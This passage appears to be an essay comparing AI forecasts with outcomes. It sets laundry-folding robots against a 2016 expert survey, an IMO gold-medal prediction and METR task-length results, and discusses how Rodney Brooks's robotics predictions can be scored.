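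Many companies have tried to automate laundry, but ten years after the first survey, none has clearly shown a robot that meets the standard for folding shirts. This counts against the 2016 forecast but doesn't refute it, because the survey's definition of "feasible" makes it hard to rule out that a rich laboratory might have built a good shirt-folding machine by 2022 if it had wanted to.

Predictions of AI's progress on thinking tasks have often been too cautious, even when experts made them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in June 2025 that AI would not win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* records that systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level the following month. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete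 software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

AI may tend to master mental tasks earlier than forecasters predict and physical tasks later, but the evidence is limited and mixed. The table has only a handful of results, and Musk's production targets were much more ambitious than most roboticists' forecasts. Some robotics forecasts were also too pessimistic, including Goldberg's comment about light bulbs. The 2016 survey is stronger evidence because the same group predicted too late a date for essays and too early a date for laundry, which differences between forecasters can't explain.

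Forecasters overestimated AI's progress on laundry, which weakens the common argument that they have underestimated AI for years and so must be underestimating how soon household robots will arrive. The best reply is that robot learning has changed since 2016, because companies now have pretrained networks and millions of videos of people doing chores, which nobody had then. If so, forecasts made since 2023 should be more accurate than the older ones.

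Brooks has published a scorecard every January since 2018, which is more than most forecasters do, but his predictions are harder to score because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early. If no robot can get around an ordinary American home until 2060, his 2030 date for an expensive product will still count as correct. His list can therefore show whether he has been too pessimistic, but it doesn't help much in estimating when things will happen.

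Brooks will have been too pessimistic about movement if NEO or a competitor can find its way around almost any customer's home, including stairs, before 2030. If that robot still can't fold a shirt as fast as a shop employee by 2033, the AI researchers will again have been too optimistic about how soon robots could fold laundry.
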